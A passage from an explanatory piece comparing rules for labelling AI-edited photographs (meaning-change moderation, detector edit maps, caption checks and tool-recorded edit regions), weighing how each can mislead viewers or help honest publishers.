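A rule based on change of meaning comes closest to what viewers care about, and YouTube and the EU guidelines broadly take this approach. Its errors come from the person applying it. The editor of the shop photograph knew that the vehicles mattered, but a moderator looking only at the altered version would see a clear pavement. Moderators may also disagree about whether smoother skin changes the meaning of a portrait. The rule works best when the person posting is honest or the original is available, and it needs an appeal process where someone can supply the original.

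Showing readers which region was edited lets them judge the content themselves, but any errors in the detector's map will mislead them. A false outline on a genuine photograph could damage the photographer's reputation. Even an accurate map doesn't show what was there before the edit, and it gives readers almost no information when it outlines the whole frame.

All four share the limit shown in the last row of the table. Yu and colleagues excluded pictures of the kind in that row from their AI examples because a genuine photograph can support a false story without any AI. A platform that wants to correct the story also has to check the caption.

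The rules can work together if the editing tool records which region it changed. The publisher then doesn't need a localizer to estimate the region, and can state in words what the edit did. The label "AI blurred the family photos" would have answered most questions about Khanna's picture, and "AI added the tears" would have done the same for the arrest photograph. This works only if the record survives uploading and the person posting is willing to disclose it, so it helps honest publishers much more than it exposes dishonest ones.
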